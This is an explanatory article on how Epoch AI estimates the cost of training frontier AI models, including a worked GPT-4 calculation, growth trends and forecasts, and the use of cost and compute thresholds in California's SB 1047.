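# Epoch AI's estimates of the cost of training frontier AI models, and their use in policy

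## How Epoch AI calculates the cost of training a model

An AI model acquires its abilities during training. The developer passes large amounts of text, images or other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters) to improve its predictions. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialized chips. Developers usually make many smaller runs beforehand to test designs, and some runs fail. The *final training run* is the one that produces the released model.

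A training run for one of the largest AI models costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Lawmakers have used such figures to decide which developers an AI law should cover, and people also cite them in arguments over whether only a few rich companies can build leading models. But companies seldom disclose these figures, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), a yearly survey of the field. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, the Index could cite only a remark by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training had cost over $100 million. OpenAI's technical report, quoted on the reference page *GPT-4*, cited competition and safety as reasons for giving no details of the hardware or the amount of computing, so outsiders have to estimate the cost.

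Much of that reconstruction comes from Epoch AI, a research nonprofit. It began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine-learning models, according to its *Making sense of AI*. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the grant-maker Coefficient Giving as by far its largest donor. It also lists paid work for clients including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the EU's AI Office. Epoch does not lobby or recommend policies, but it publishes estimates of policies' effects, such as how many developers a given threshold would cover.

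Epoch's first study of training costs, *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), estimated costs for 124 systems from the computing each had needed and the general price-performance of chips at the time. For the 2024 AI Index, Ben Cottier and Robi Rahman of Epoch instead used prices for the actual hardware. They identified 138 large models that qualified and had enough information to estimate costs for 48 of them, based on what cloud companies charge to rent out chips. Stanford HAI warned that some developers had bought their hardware, so their true costs might differ. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues tried to address this in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), with a grant from the AI Index. They revised the paper in February 2025, but Epoch's web summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), still uses the first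 version's figures, which are slightly different. For example, it counts 45 frontier models, while the revised paper counts 41.

### Four measures of cost

The question "What did GPT-4 cost?" has several correct answers, because "cost" can refer to different things. Two of the measures below use the *chip-hour*, which is one AI chip used for one hour.

| Measure | What it counts | Estimate for GPT-4 |
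|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost | The up-front price of the chips, servers and networking for the training run | $800 million |
| Amortized cost | The part of the hardware's value that the final training run uses up; Epoch's headline estimates add electricity | $40 million |
| Cloud-price cost | Chip-hours multiplied by the rental price of a chip-hour | $78 million |
| Development cost | Computing for experiments as well as the final run, plus the pay of research staff | $90 million for hardware, before staff and energy |

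GPT-4's acquisition cost is twenty times its amortized cost because training occupied the chips for about three months, and OpenAI could still use them for something else afterwards. Cottier and colleagues consider amortized cost more useful for understanding the economics of training and running models over time, and acquisition cost more useful for judging how much capital a newcomer needs. Altman's figure of "over $100 million" is closest to development cost when staff pay is included. Using another definition, *Report on frontier model training* put GPT-4's cost at half a billion dollars, based on companies' reported spending and fundraising, including a leaked figure of over $400 million for OpenAI's spending on computing and data in 2022.

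### Models, prices and training compute

Cottier and colleagues started from Epoch's database of 796 notable AI models. They kept the 276 that were released between October 2015 and December 2023 and for which Epoch had an estimate of *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Of these, 41 were *frontier models*, which they defined as models that ranked in the top ten for training compute when they were released. Adding small models to the database doesn't change this selection, as it would if the cut-off were, say, the top fifth of models each year.

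Epoch AI also compiled 142 hardware prices from 2015 to 2023, covering 24 types of chip. Ninety were rental prices and 52 were purchase prices, so there are on average only about two purchase prices per type of chip.

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its model database, describes two main ways to arrive at the number. When the design of a model is public, Epoch counts operations. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter to process one token (a word or piece of a word), and about four more to work out how the parameters should change, so training compute comes to about 6 × parameters × tokens. When the design is secret but something is known about the hardware, Epoch uses

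training compute = chip-time × peak speed of the chip × utilization

where *utilization* is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. For large runs it is typically 30 to 50 percent, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. The equation also works backwards. From training compute and a plausible utilization, one can recover the chip-hours, which is what a cost estimate needs. Epoch's total includes the training of any existing model that a developer built upon, but it records later fine-tuning (further training for a particular task or style) in a separate column.

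### The amortized method

The calculation begins with the price of a single chip. Cottier and colleagues took the earliest price they could find and scaled it up twice:

acquisition cost per chip = chip price × server factor × networking factor

The server factor covers the processors, memory and internal wiring around the chips, and the manufacturer's markup. Epoch AI calculated it by dividing the price of Nvidia's eight-chip DGX server by eight times the price of one chip. This gave 1.54 for the P100 chip, 1.69 for the V100 and 1.66 for the A100. For every other chip, Epoch AI used the mean, about 1.64. Very large clusters more often use a different type of Nvidia server, the HGX, but Epoch AI found too little information about its price. The networking factor covers the equipment that links servers to each other. By one estimate, based on Nvidia's reference design for an H100 cluster,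 this equipment makes up 19 percent of the total cost. Dividing the total by the remaining 81 percent gives a factor of 1.23.

Next comes depreciation. Epoch had earlier found that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips grows by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 38 percent. If new chips offer 38 percent more for the money, last year's chip should be worth about 72 percent of what it cost. So the value at the start of training is

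start value per chip = acquisition cost per chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI counts depreciation from 90 days after the product goes on the market, to allow for delivery. The start date of training is often unknown, so Epoch AI estimates it by taking the model's publication date and subtracting the training time and another 60 days for evaluation and writing up. If the training time is also unknown, it uses the median of the known cases, about 33 days.

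The amortized cost is the value the hardware loses while the run is going on. To calculate this exactly, one needs the number of chips and the length of the run separately, and often only their product is available. The authors therefore used a straight-line approximation:

amortized hardware cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. For a run of a full year, the approximation would give a loss of 32 percent, while the exact figure is 28 percent. The error is smaller for actual runs, which are much shorter.

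This method assigns a training run the cost of hardware only for the weeks the run uses it, so the cost of a cluster standing idle before or after is not counted toward any run. Epoch AI also ignores hardware failures, with better reason. When a research collaboration trained the open model BLOOM on 384 A100s, one or two failed each week. Even if every failure had been permanent, the chips would have lasted 3.7 years on average, and Nvidia repairs or replaces defective ones under warranty.

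Electricity is the last component:

energy cost = electricity price × rated power × share of rated power drawn × overhead of the data center × chip-hours

A chip's rated power here includes its share of the server's power. Epoch AI assumed that during training Nvidia's chips draw 75 percent of their rated power on average, and Google's chips 43 percent. It added 10 percent for cooling and power distribution at the data centers of the largest technology companies, and 25 percent elsewhere. It then priced the electricity at the average industrial rate for the year the model came out.

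### GPT-4 by hand

The paper contains nearly everything needed to repeat the estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI trained the model on Nvidia A100 chips, which Cottier and colleagues price at $15,000 each in 2020. Including its share of the server and network, each chip costs $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23, or about $30,600.

Nvidia released the A100 in May 2020, so with the 90-day allowance, depreciation starts in mid-August 2020. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, says the run took 90 to 100 days, so it started around May 2022, about 1.75 years after the chips became available. Dividing $30,600 by 10^(0.14 × 1.75), or 1.76, gives about $17,400 per chip.

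*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) takes a figure of 57 million chip-hours (about 6,500 chip-years) from Epoch's dataset. Multiplying the chip-years by $17,400 and by 0.32 gives a hardware cost of roughly $36.5 million.

Electricity adds $2.7 million to the cost. An A100 has a rated power of 400 watts, which Epoch AI multiplies by 1.82 to include the rest of the server. At 75 percent of rated power, plus 10 percent for the data center, each chip draws about 0.6 kilowatts, and the whole run uses about 34 million kilowatt-hours. Epoch AI's estimate uses a price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to the American industrial price in 2023. The total cost is about $39 million, and Epoch AI's published table of model costs lists $40 million.

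The method is reproducible, but that doesn't show that the inputs are right. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that, according to leaked data analyzed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At the midpoint of 95 days, that is exactly 57 million chip-hours. At $30,600 each, the chips would have cost $765 million, near the published acquisition cost of $800 million. Epoch's compute estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is consistent with the leak, because 57 million A100-hours could deliver it at 33 percent utilization, which is in the normal range. But Epoch AI says that this estimate also relies on secondhand reporting about the hardware and the duration, so an error in the leak would make all these numbers wrong.

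The price of the chips is also uncertain, since a customer who orders 25,000 is unlikely to pay the list price. Epoch kept the factors of 1.64 and 1.23 in its later work on computing clusters but took 15 percent off the result for bulk discounts, as described on another methods page, *Estimation*. The same discount would lower the GPT-4 estimate to about $34 million.

### Chips without a price

Google trains its models on chips it designs, called TPUs (tensor processing units). When Cottier and colleagues wrote their paper, Google rented out some TPUs through its cloud service but had never sold any, so the researchers had no purchase price to use. They instead made a low and a high estimate of the cost.

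The low estimate of a TPU's cost is based on manufacturing cost. Epoch AI estimated that an Nvidia H100, with its share of the server, costs $8,665 to make. It scaled this by the TPU's speed relative to the H100, then adjusted for the date, because the same performance cost more to produce in earlier years. For the fourth-generation TPU of 2021, which has 28 percent of an H100's speed, the chip alone comes to about $2,200. This leaves out Google's spending on design and the higher unit costs of a smaller production run. The high estimate, about $12,100, is what an Nvidia chip of equal performance would have sold for at the time. That price includes a markup that Google does not pay itself. Epoch AI used the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product), which is about $5,200. Its figures for the three earlier generations are also between $5,000 and $5,500.

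With server and networking costs included, a fourth-generation TPU costs Google about $10,400 in this model, a third of the figure for an A100 of similar speed. This is the main reason Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023, has a lower amortized cost than GPT-4 ($30 million against $40 million), although Epoch AI estimates that it took more than twice as much training compute. At cloud prices the order reverses, and Stanford HAI puts Gemini Ultra at $191 million and GPT-4 at $78 million. Google probably does get its computing cheaply, but how cheaply is a guess between two numbers that differ by more than a factor of five.

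### Cloud prices

The cloud-price method needs far fewer assumptions:

cloud-price cost = chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour

Cottier and colleagues matched each model to the provider its developer most likely used, such as Microsoft's Azure for OpenAI, and to the price dated nearest to when the developer would have obtained the hardware. They used the rate for customers who commit to three years, even though a training run lasts months, because listed prices are negotiable and the three-year rate seemed closest to what a developer would pay. When they asked several providers for quotes, the offers could be well below the public rates. Where no exact match existed, they used the price for a similar chip or a nearby date.

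Estimates based on rental prices are on average about twice as high as amortized ones. If the AI Index used the same 57 million chip-hours for GPT-4, its $78 million works out at $1.37 per hour, against about 70 cents in the amortized calculation. The authors conclude that rental prices overstate what frontier developers pay, since most own their hardware or have private agreements, and they recommend the amortized method wherever there is enough data. That is reasonable, but part of the gap reflects real costs. Besides profit, rental prices have to cover a cloud company's buildings, technicians and loans, and a developer that owns a data center has those expenses too. Epoch AI also used the simpler rental-price method in later estimates of OpenAI's spending on computing, at $1.50 to $3 an hour for Nvidia's H100.

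### Experiments and staff

Development cost is the most ambitious and least certain of the measures. Cottier and colleagues estimated it only for GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3.

To include experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, Epoch AI multiplied the compute used in the final run by a factor that most likely lies between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. The evidence for this range is limited and varied. The smaller versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI described alongside the main one imply a factor of at least 1.14, and the true value must be higher, since OpenAI will have run experiments it did not describe. The developers of OPT-175B estimated their total cost at about twice that of the largest run. For BLOOM, about 63 percent of the compute went to smaller models, which implies a factor of 2.7. Epoch AI chose the upper limit of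 4 because it thought it plausible that a developer would need several large experiments before the final run, not because of any particular case.

Epoch AI estimated staff costs from the list of contributors in each model's technical report. It multiplied the number of names by the share of working time each person gave to the project, their annual pay, and the duration of the project. It assumed that the share of time ranged from 5 to 80 percent, with a median of 20 percent. Pay figures came from two websites that collect salary data, and ranged from $210,000 to $690,000 a year, with a median of $330,000. Nearly all of that range comes from company shares, which were hard to value at young firms such as OpenAI. GPT-4's report names 284 contributors. Using the median values, that is equivalent to 57 full-time staff, who would cost about $19 million for each year of development.

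Contributor lists are an imperfect basis for estimating staff costs, because companies differ in whom they credit. Gemini's report lists 941 people. Epoch AI assumed that the 428 in the lowest category of contributor had each spent about 1 percent of their time on the model, and suspected that even this was too high.

### Costs outside the estimates

The paper's own calculations all exclude the cost of buying training data, and the amortized figures also exclude the cost of the data center building and its power and cooling equipment. Cottier and colleagues say both costs could be significant. They also left out maintenance, the pay of operations and data center staff, and interest on money borrowed to buy hardware. These omissions make the estimates too low, while using list prices for chips makes them too high, and the paper does not contain enough information to tell which effect is larger.

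Development cost covers the work that led to one model. A company's *R&D compute* is a wider category that includes all the computing it uses for research and training rather than for serving customers. Some of that computing goes to projects that never lead to a release, so adding up per-model estimates will not give the total.

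## What the estimates found and how they have held up

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost of training a frontier model grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9, from 2016 to the end of 2023. At that rate, costs double every nine and a half months and grow about eightyfold in five years. The two most expensive models in the sample were GPT-4, at $40 million, and Gemini Ultra, at $30 million. GPT-3, released in 2020, cost about $2 million.

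The authors obtained the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of cost against release date. They did the same for their other measures of cost:

| Measure | Growth per year | 90% interval | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost, with electricity | 2.4× | 2.0–2.9× | 41 |
| The same, without models trained on TPUs | 3.0× | 2.4–3.7× | 22 |
| Cloud-price cost | 2.5× | 2.1–3.1× | 36 |
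| Acquisition cost | 2.5× | 2.1–3.0× | 40 |

Cloud-price costs are about twice the amortized ones, but the two have grown at nearly the same rate. Leaving out the TPU models changes the growth rate more. It removes almost half the sample, and the remaining models fit the trend more closely, with release date explaining 77 percent of the variation in their costs, against 58 percent for the full set. Since Epoch AI had to guess what TPUs cost Google, anyone who distrusts those guesses has reason to prefer a growth rate near threefold a year.

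Epoch also publishes the trend under the headline *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months for the largest AI* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024). Doubling every eight months corresponds to growth of 2.8 times a year, but the text beneath the headline gives 2.4.

### Where the money goes

On average, 44 percent of the amortized cost goes to the AI chips, 29 percent to other server parts, 17 percent to networking and 9 percent to energy. Most of this breakdown follows from the method's assumptions. Epoch AI assumed that networking makes up 19 percent of hardware cost in every cluster, and hardware is 91 percent of the total, so networking comes to 17 percent. The split between chips and other server parts similarly comes from three price comparisons. Only the energy share draws on much information about individual models.

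Energy is a small part of the cost of training, but a large run still needs a lot of power at once. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the power capacity needed for frontier training had grown by a factor of 2.2 each year, and that Gemini Ultra, the highest in their data, needed about 35 megawatts. If that trend continued, a frontier run would draw a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, in 2028.

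Research staff are a major expense when the estimates cover a model's whole development. For GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, staff account for 29 to 49 percent of development cost, computing hardware for 47 to 64 percent and energy for 2 to 6 percent. Excluding equity, the staff portion falls to between 19 and 33 percent. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, partly because Google's chips have a low estimated cost and partly because its technical report credits many people.

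Staff accounted for a similar share of development costs for GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the number of credited contributors rose from 25 to 284 and hardware costs rose from $4 million to $90 million. If that pattern continued, spending on researchers would grow about as fast as spending on chips. The authors warn against extending it to later models based on four cases.

### How accurate the estimates are

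To measure the uncertainty, Cottier and colleagues gave each input a plausible range, then recalculated the cost many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. For a model trained on GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells, the 90 percent interval runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate. For a model trained on TPUs, it runs from 0.2 to 5 times. That gives a range of $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4 and $6 million to $150 million for Gemini Ultra, so the estimates do not establish which model cost more. The largest source of error for GPU models is the number of chip-hours, which is uncertain by a factor of three. Acquisition costs are more certain, within a factor of two for GPUs, because they do not depend on how long the training run lasted.

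Epoch AI found only two models with independently reported costs that it could compare with its estimates. A €3 million grant for BLOOM covered both the final training run and experiments. The final run used 37 percent of the project's energy, so its share of the grant comes to about $1.2 million. The amortized method gives $0.8 million and the cloud-price method $2 million. According to Meta's training log, OPT-175B cost $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. The cloud-price estimate of $1.5 million is 25 percent too low, and the amortized estimate of $700,000 is 65 percent too low.

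These errors are within the stated margins, but the amortized method underestimated the cost in both cases, as one would expect, because it leaves out buildings, maintenance and interest. Neither case is much evidence of how accurate the estimates are for models as large as GPT-4, which took about fifty times as much compute as OPT-175B.

The growth rate is more reliable than any single cost estimate, because an error that affects every model equally cancels out. If Epoch had overestimated every chip price by half, the line on the graph would be higher but its slope would be the same. Epoch tested how much its results depended on several assumptions. Within the uncertainty of the depreciation rate it used, slower depreciation lowered costs by 15 percent on average, and faster depreciation raised them by 10 percent. An extreme rate raised them by 30 percent. Neither these changes nor different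 assumptions about when developers bought their chips and began training significantly changed the growth rate. Using the top 3, 5 or 20 models instead of the top 10 also gave similar results.

Errors that grow or shrink over time do not cancel out. The TPU prices may be one example, since removing them changes the slope. Secrecy could cause another, if developers disclose less about their newest models than about older ones. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels its compute figures "confident" if they should be right within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 30. A few speculative figures for recent models could change the slope.

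### The billion-dollar forecast

Cottier and colleagues predicted that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4, released in March 2023, which leaves about 3.8 years of growth:

$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

Growth of 2.0 times a year, the lower end of the interval, gives a cost of $560 million, and growth of 2.9 times, the upper end, gives $2.3 billion. At the central rate, the cost passes $1 billion in November 2026. The starting point, GPT-4's cost, is also uncertain. The central forecast would be about $330 million if GPT-4 cost $12 million, and about $4.5 billion if it cost $160 million.

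By mid-2025 costs were above this trend. The most expensive model in Epoch AI's table is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The trend gives a little over $300 million for that date, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million (rounded to $500 million in the table). Growth from GPT-4's cost to that figure works out to 2.9 times a year, the top of the original interval.

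Epoch calculated Grok 4's cost in two ways. It multiplied 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, and it added depreciation to the cost of electricity. Both methods gave $490 million, but they use the same number of chip-hours, which Epoch inferred from what was known about Grok 3 and from xAI's often vague statements about scaling up.

This estimate may be too low. Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. To perform that many operations in 246 million chip-hours, the chips would have had to run at about 57 percent of their peak speed in the usual 16-bit number format, above the typical 30 to 50 percent. At 40 percent, the run would have taken about 350 million chip-hours and cost roughly $700 million. Alternatively, xAI may have used a less precise number format for part of the run, which lets the same chip work faster.

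At rental prices, though, Grok 4 cost less than expected. GPT-4 cost $78 million at cloud prices, and growth of 2.5 times a year from there gives about $650 million for July 2025. The rental and amortized figures differed by a factor of two for GPT-4 but were the same for Grok 4, so whether costs have risen faster than the trend depends on which measure is used.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, probably cost somewhat less to train than Grok 4. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Values from the middle of each range give about $390 million. The lowest values give $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion, but either combination is unlikely.

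Some people in the industry expected a billion-dollar training run much sooner. In July 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that models then in training cost "more like a billion" dollars (Shibu 2024, *How Much Does It Cost to Develop and Train AI?*). The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 are about half that or less, though Amodei may have been counting more than the final training run. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025). That is close to the estimate for GPT-4, released two years earlier.

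The training runs most likely to have cost more than $1 billion are those of 2026, but there is little evidence about them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Caijing's *GPT6正式发布* (2026) describes it as the company's largest training run to date, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, the chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Estimating the cost also requires the length of the run and a price per chip-hour. A 100-day run on 100,000 chips would have cost $1 billion at about $4.20 per chip-hour. A 165-day run, the longest Epoch considered for GPT-4.5, would have reached $1 billion at about $2.50 per chip-hour. Epoch used about $2 for the older H100, so a cost above $1 billion is plausible but not established.

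Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but that figure covers the whole company, including the cost of serving customers. In early December 2026, Epoch AI's cost table still listed no model newer than Grok 4. No estimate in the table exceeds $1 billion, but the table omits the newer models that would test the forecast. Nobody outside the companies can say whether the forecast was right until developers disclose more about those models.

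### Why Epoch now gives a higher growth rate

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training costs at 3.5 times a year. The page does not state which models or years this covers, and Epoch's cost table still gives 2.4 times a year. Projected over four years, costs would grow 33-fold at the lower rate and 150-fold at the higher one.

The higher figure does fit Epoch's other current numbers. If developers use more compute but each dollar also buys more of it, then

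growth in cost ≈ growth in training compute ÷ growth in chip performance per dollar

Training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Dividing the first by the second implies that training costs grow by a factor of 3.4 a year, with a range of 2.7 to 4.0 based on the 90 percent interval for compute growth (4 to 6). This is only a consistency check on Epoch's estimate of 3.5 for cost growth, since Epoch may have derived that estimate from the same data and the two trends start in different years.

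Part of the difference from 2.4 probably comes from the choice of models. Cottier and colleagues tracked the top ten models of any kind since 2016, including image classifiers and game-playing systems, and many of them ran on Google's cheap TPUs. The compute trend covers only language models since 2020.

The depreciation rate in the 2024 paper implies that a dollar bought 38 percent more computing each year. Combined with cost growth of 2.4 times a year, that gives compute growth of only 3.3 times a year, while Epoch AI puts the actual growth for frontier models at around 4. Changes in number formats may help explain the gap. The 38 percent applies to chips working at 32-bit precision, but developers had moved to shorter formats, which Epoch AI credits with an eightfold improvement in ten years, or about 1.23 times a year. Including that gain raises the estimate of compute growth to 4.1 times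 a year. A developer can make each such switch only once, so if these gains are running out, further growth in compute will cost more than it used to.

For the most expensive models, a rate between the two, near 3 times a year, has the best direct support. The estimated cost rose about 2.9 times a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and again from GPT-4 to Grok 4. All three were trained on Nvidia chips, and the figure is close to the 3.0 that Cottier and colleagues found without TPUs. If costs had risen 3.5 times a year, Grok 4 would have cost about $730 million.

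Epoch's study of leading AI supercomputers found that their hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, well below the factor of 2.4 for amortized training cost. Amortized cost also depends on how long a run uses the machine, and training runs have been getting longer by a factor of about 1.2 a year. Multiplying 1.9 by 1.2 gives about 2.3, close to the growth rate of amortized cost.

That explanation is incomplete, because Epoch's direct estimates show the cost of training clusters growing faster. Cottier and colleagues found growth of 2.5 times a year for frontier models, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses about 3 times a year for the largest training run. Cottier and colleagues attribute a similar mismatch in their own results to each analysis covering different models. A list of leading supercomputers can also include machines that never trained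 a record-breaking model.

### The final run's share of research computing

All these trends concern final training runs, which are a small part of what AI companies spend on computing for research and training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

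| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Total spending ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

The remaining money paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released, among other things. OpenAI's total comes from press reports of documents shown to investors, which gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research spending $2 billion in 2024. If OpenAI spread it over four years, the total would be $7 billion and the final runs' share about 7 percent.

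The totals for the Chinese companies are firmer, but Denain and Wu still had to estimate the cost of the final runs, mostly from training compute, assumed utilization and rental prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose run cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 percent, but that figure is too low because the spending total still includes research on them. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware the company owns, so its true share may be below 12.3 percent.

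The shares also measure spending rather than computing operations. Chips often sit idle between experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

Even so, the ratios in the last column of the table are all above the range of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues assumed for developing a single model. This does not refute their multiplier, because a company's total also includes work on other models and on abandoned ideas. BLOOM and OPT-175B, which supplied much of the evidence for the multiplier, were single projects with little other research to include in the total.

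The multiplier may nonetheless be out of date, because its evidence comes from models released by 2022. Since then, developers have put far more effort into post-training, in which a model already trained on a large body of text is trained further in particular skills, such as reasoning through a problem. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that new post-training techniques could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the earlier compute, but needed many experiments to get right. OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but more for GPT-5's development as a whole. The company's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

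## Cost and compute as legal thresholds

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the developers of the most powerful AI models need a test that a company can apply to itself, preferably before it starts training. At that point the developer knows roughly how much compute it plans to use and what that will cost, but it cannot yet measure the model's abilities. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) adds, citing earlier work by Heim and Koessler, that both quantities tend to rise with a model's capabilities and risks, and that outsiders can verify them. A *compute threshold* is a legal trigger set at an amount of training compute, and a *cost threshold* is one set at an amount of money spent on training. Either can spare small developers from having to comply.

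### California's SB 1047

The best-known attempt to combine the two is SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols, to be able to shut their models down, and to hire outside auditors. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a new model only if it met both of these conditions:

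- training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations
- that computing cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud compute when training began, as the developer reasonably assessed it

A developer that fine-tuned a covered model would have become responsible for the resulting model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2026 the dollar amounts would have risen with California's consumer price index. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the compute figures each year but, as the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech points out, could not have adjusted the dollar amounts.

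The compute figure matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described a bill that covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations or likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. In June, Wiener dropped the performance test and added a cost test, so that the bill covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million.

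The change reversed how the law's coverage would shift over time. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so under the April wording the law would have covered smaller and smaller training runs. Under the June wording, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations was exempt whatever it could do, and cheaper computing would exempt some models above that threshold too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the change for this reason in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. But he expected it to matter little, because the leading developers would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model, and the earlier version already let developers behind the leaders claim an exemption. The new wording also addressed critics' warnings that the bill would burden academics and small businesses.

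Epoch's estimates had no documented role in this. Cottier and colleagues published their paper at the end of May 2024, after the Senate had passed the bill with its compute figure. The dollar figure followed within days, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), took the size of existing models from a post by the investment firm Factorial Funds and a leaked description of GPT-4.

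### Which cost the law counts

Which training runs a $100 million threshold covers depends on how the law defines cost. The table shows GPT-4's cost under several definitions. The last column gives the size of the training run that would have reached $100 million at GPT-4's prices, assuming that cost rises in proportion to compute.

| Measure | GPT-4 | Over $100 million? | Run that would reach $100 million |
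|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost | $40 million | No | 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Cloud-price cost (SB 1047's measure) | $78 million | No | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Development cost, with staff and energy | roughly $140–190 million | Yes | 1.1–1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Acquisition cost | $800 million | Yes | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP |

The development figure is the $90 million hardware estimate divided by 47 to 64 percent, the share of development cost that Cottier and colleagues attribute to hardware. OpenAI's only public figure, Altman's "over $100 million", would also put GPT-4 above the $100 million threshold, though Altman did not say which costs he was including. SB 1047 would have exempted GPT-4 whichever cost figure was used, because the model's training compute was only about a fifth of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Whether a law with only a dollar threshold covered GPT-4 would have depended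 on how the law defined cost.

Cloud prices are a sensible basis for a legal threshold, even though they overstate what most frontier developers pay. They give the same cost for a training run whether the developer owns or rents its chips, and developers can't lower that figure by changing how they depreciate their hardware. The bill used the same measure for fines, which could reach 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model just over the threshold, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. Fines based on amortized cost would have been about half as large.

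Epoch's estimates can help a legislature choose a threshold, but they are too uncertain to show which models exceed it. For example, the 90 percent interval for GPT-4's amortized cost includes $100 million, so the estimate cannot show whether GPT-4 would exceed a threshold of that amount. A regulator would need the developer's own records.

### What 10^26 operations cost

How SB 1047's two conditions relate depends on the price of computing:

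cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Nvidia's H100 performs up to 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in the usual 16-bit format. Performing 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilization, or about 80 million at 35 percent.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost at 40% utilization | Cost at 35% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | $119 million | $136 million |
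| $2.00 | $140 million | $160 million |
| $2.35 | $165 million | $189 million |

At $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs $140 to $160 million, so the compute condition is harder to meet than the cost condition. Denain and Wu use the same formula but assume a utilization of only 15 to 35 percent, because they apply it to the H800, a version of the chip with slower memory and slower links to other chips. At 15 percent utilization, the run would cost about $370 million.

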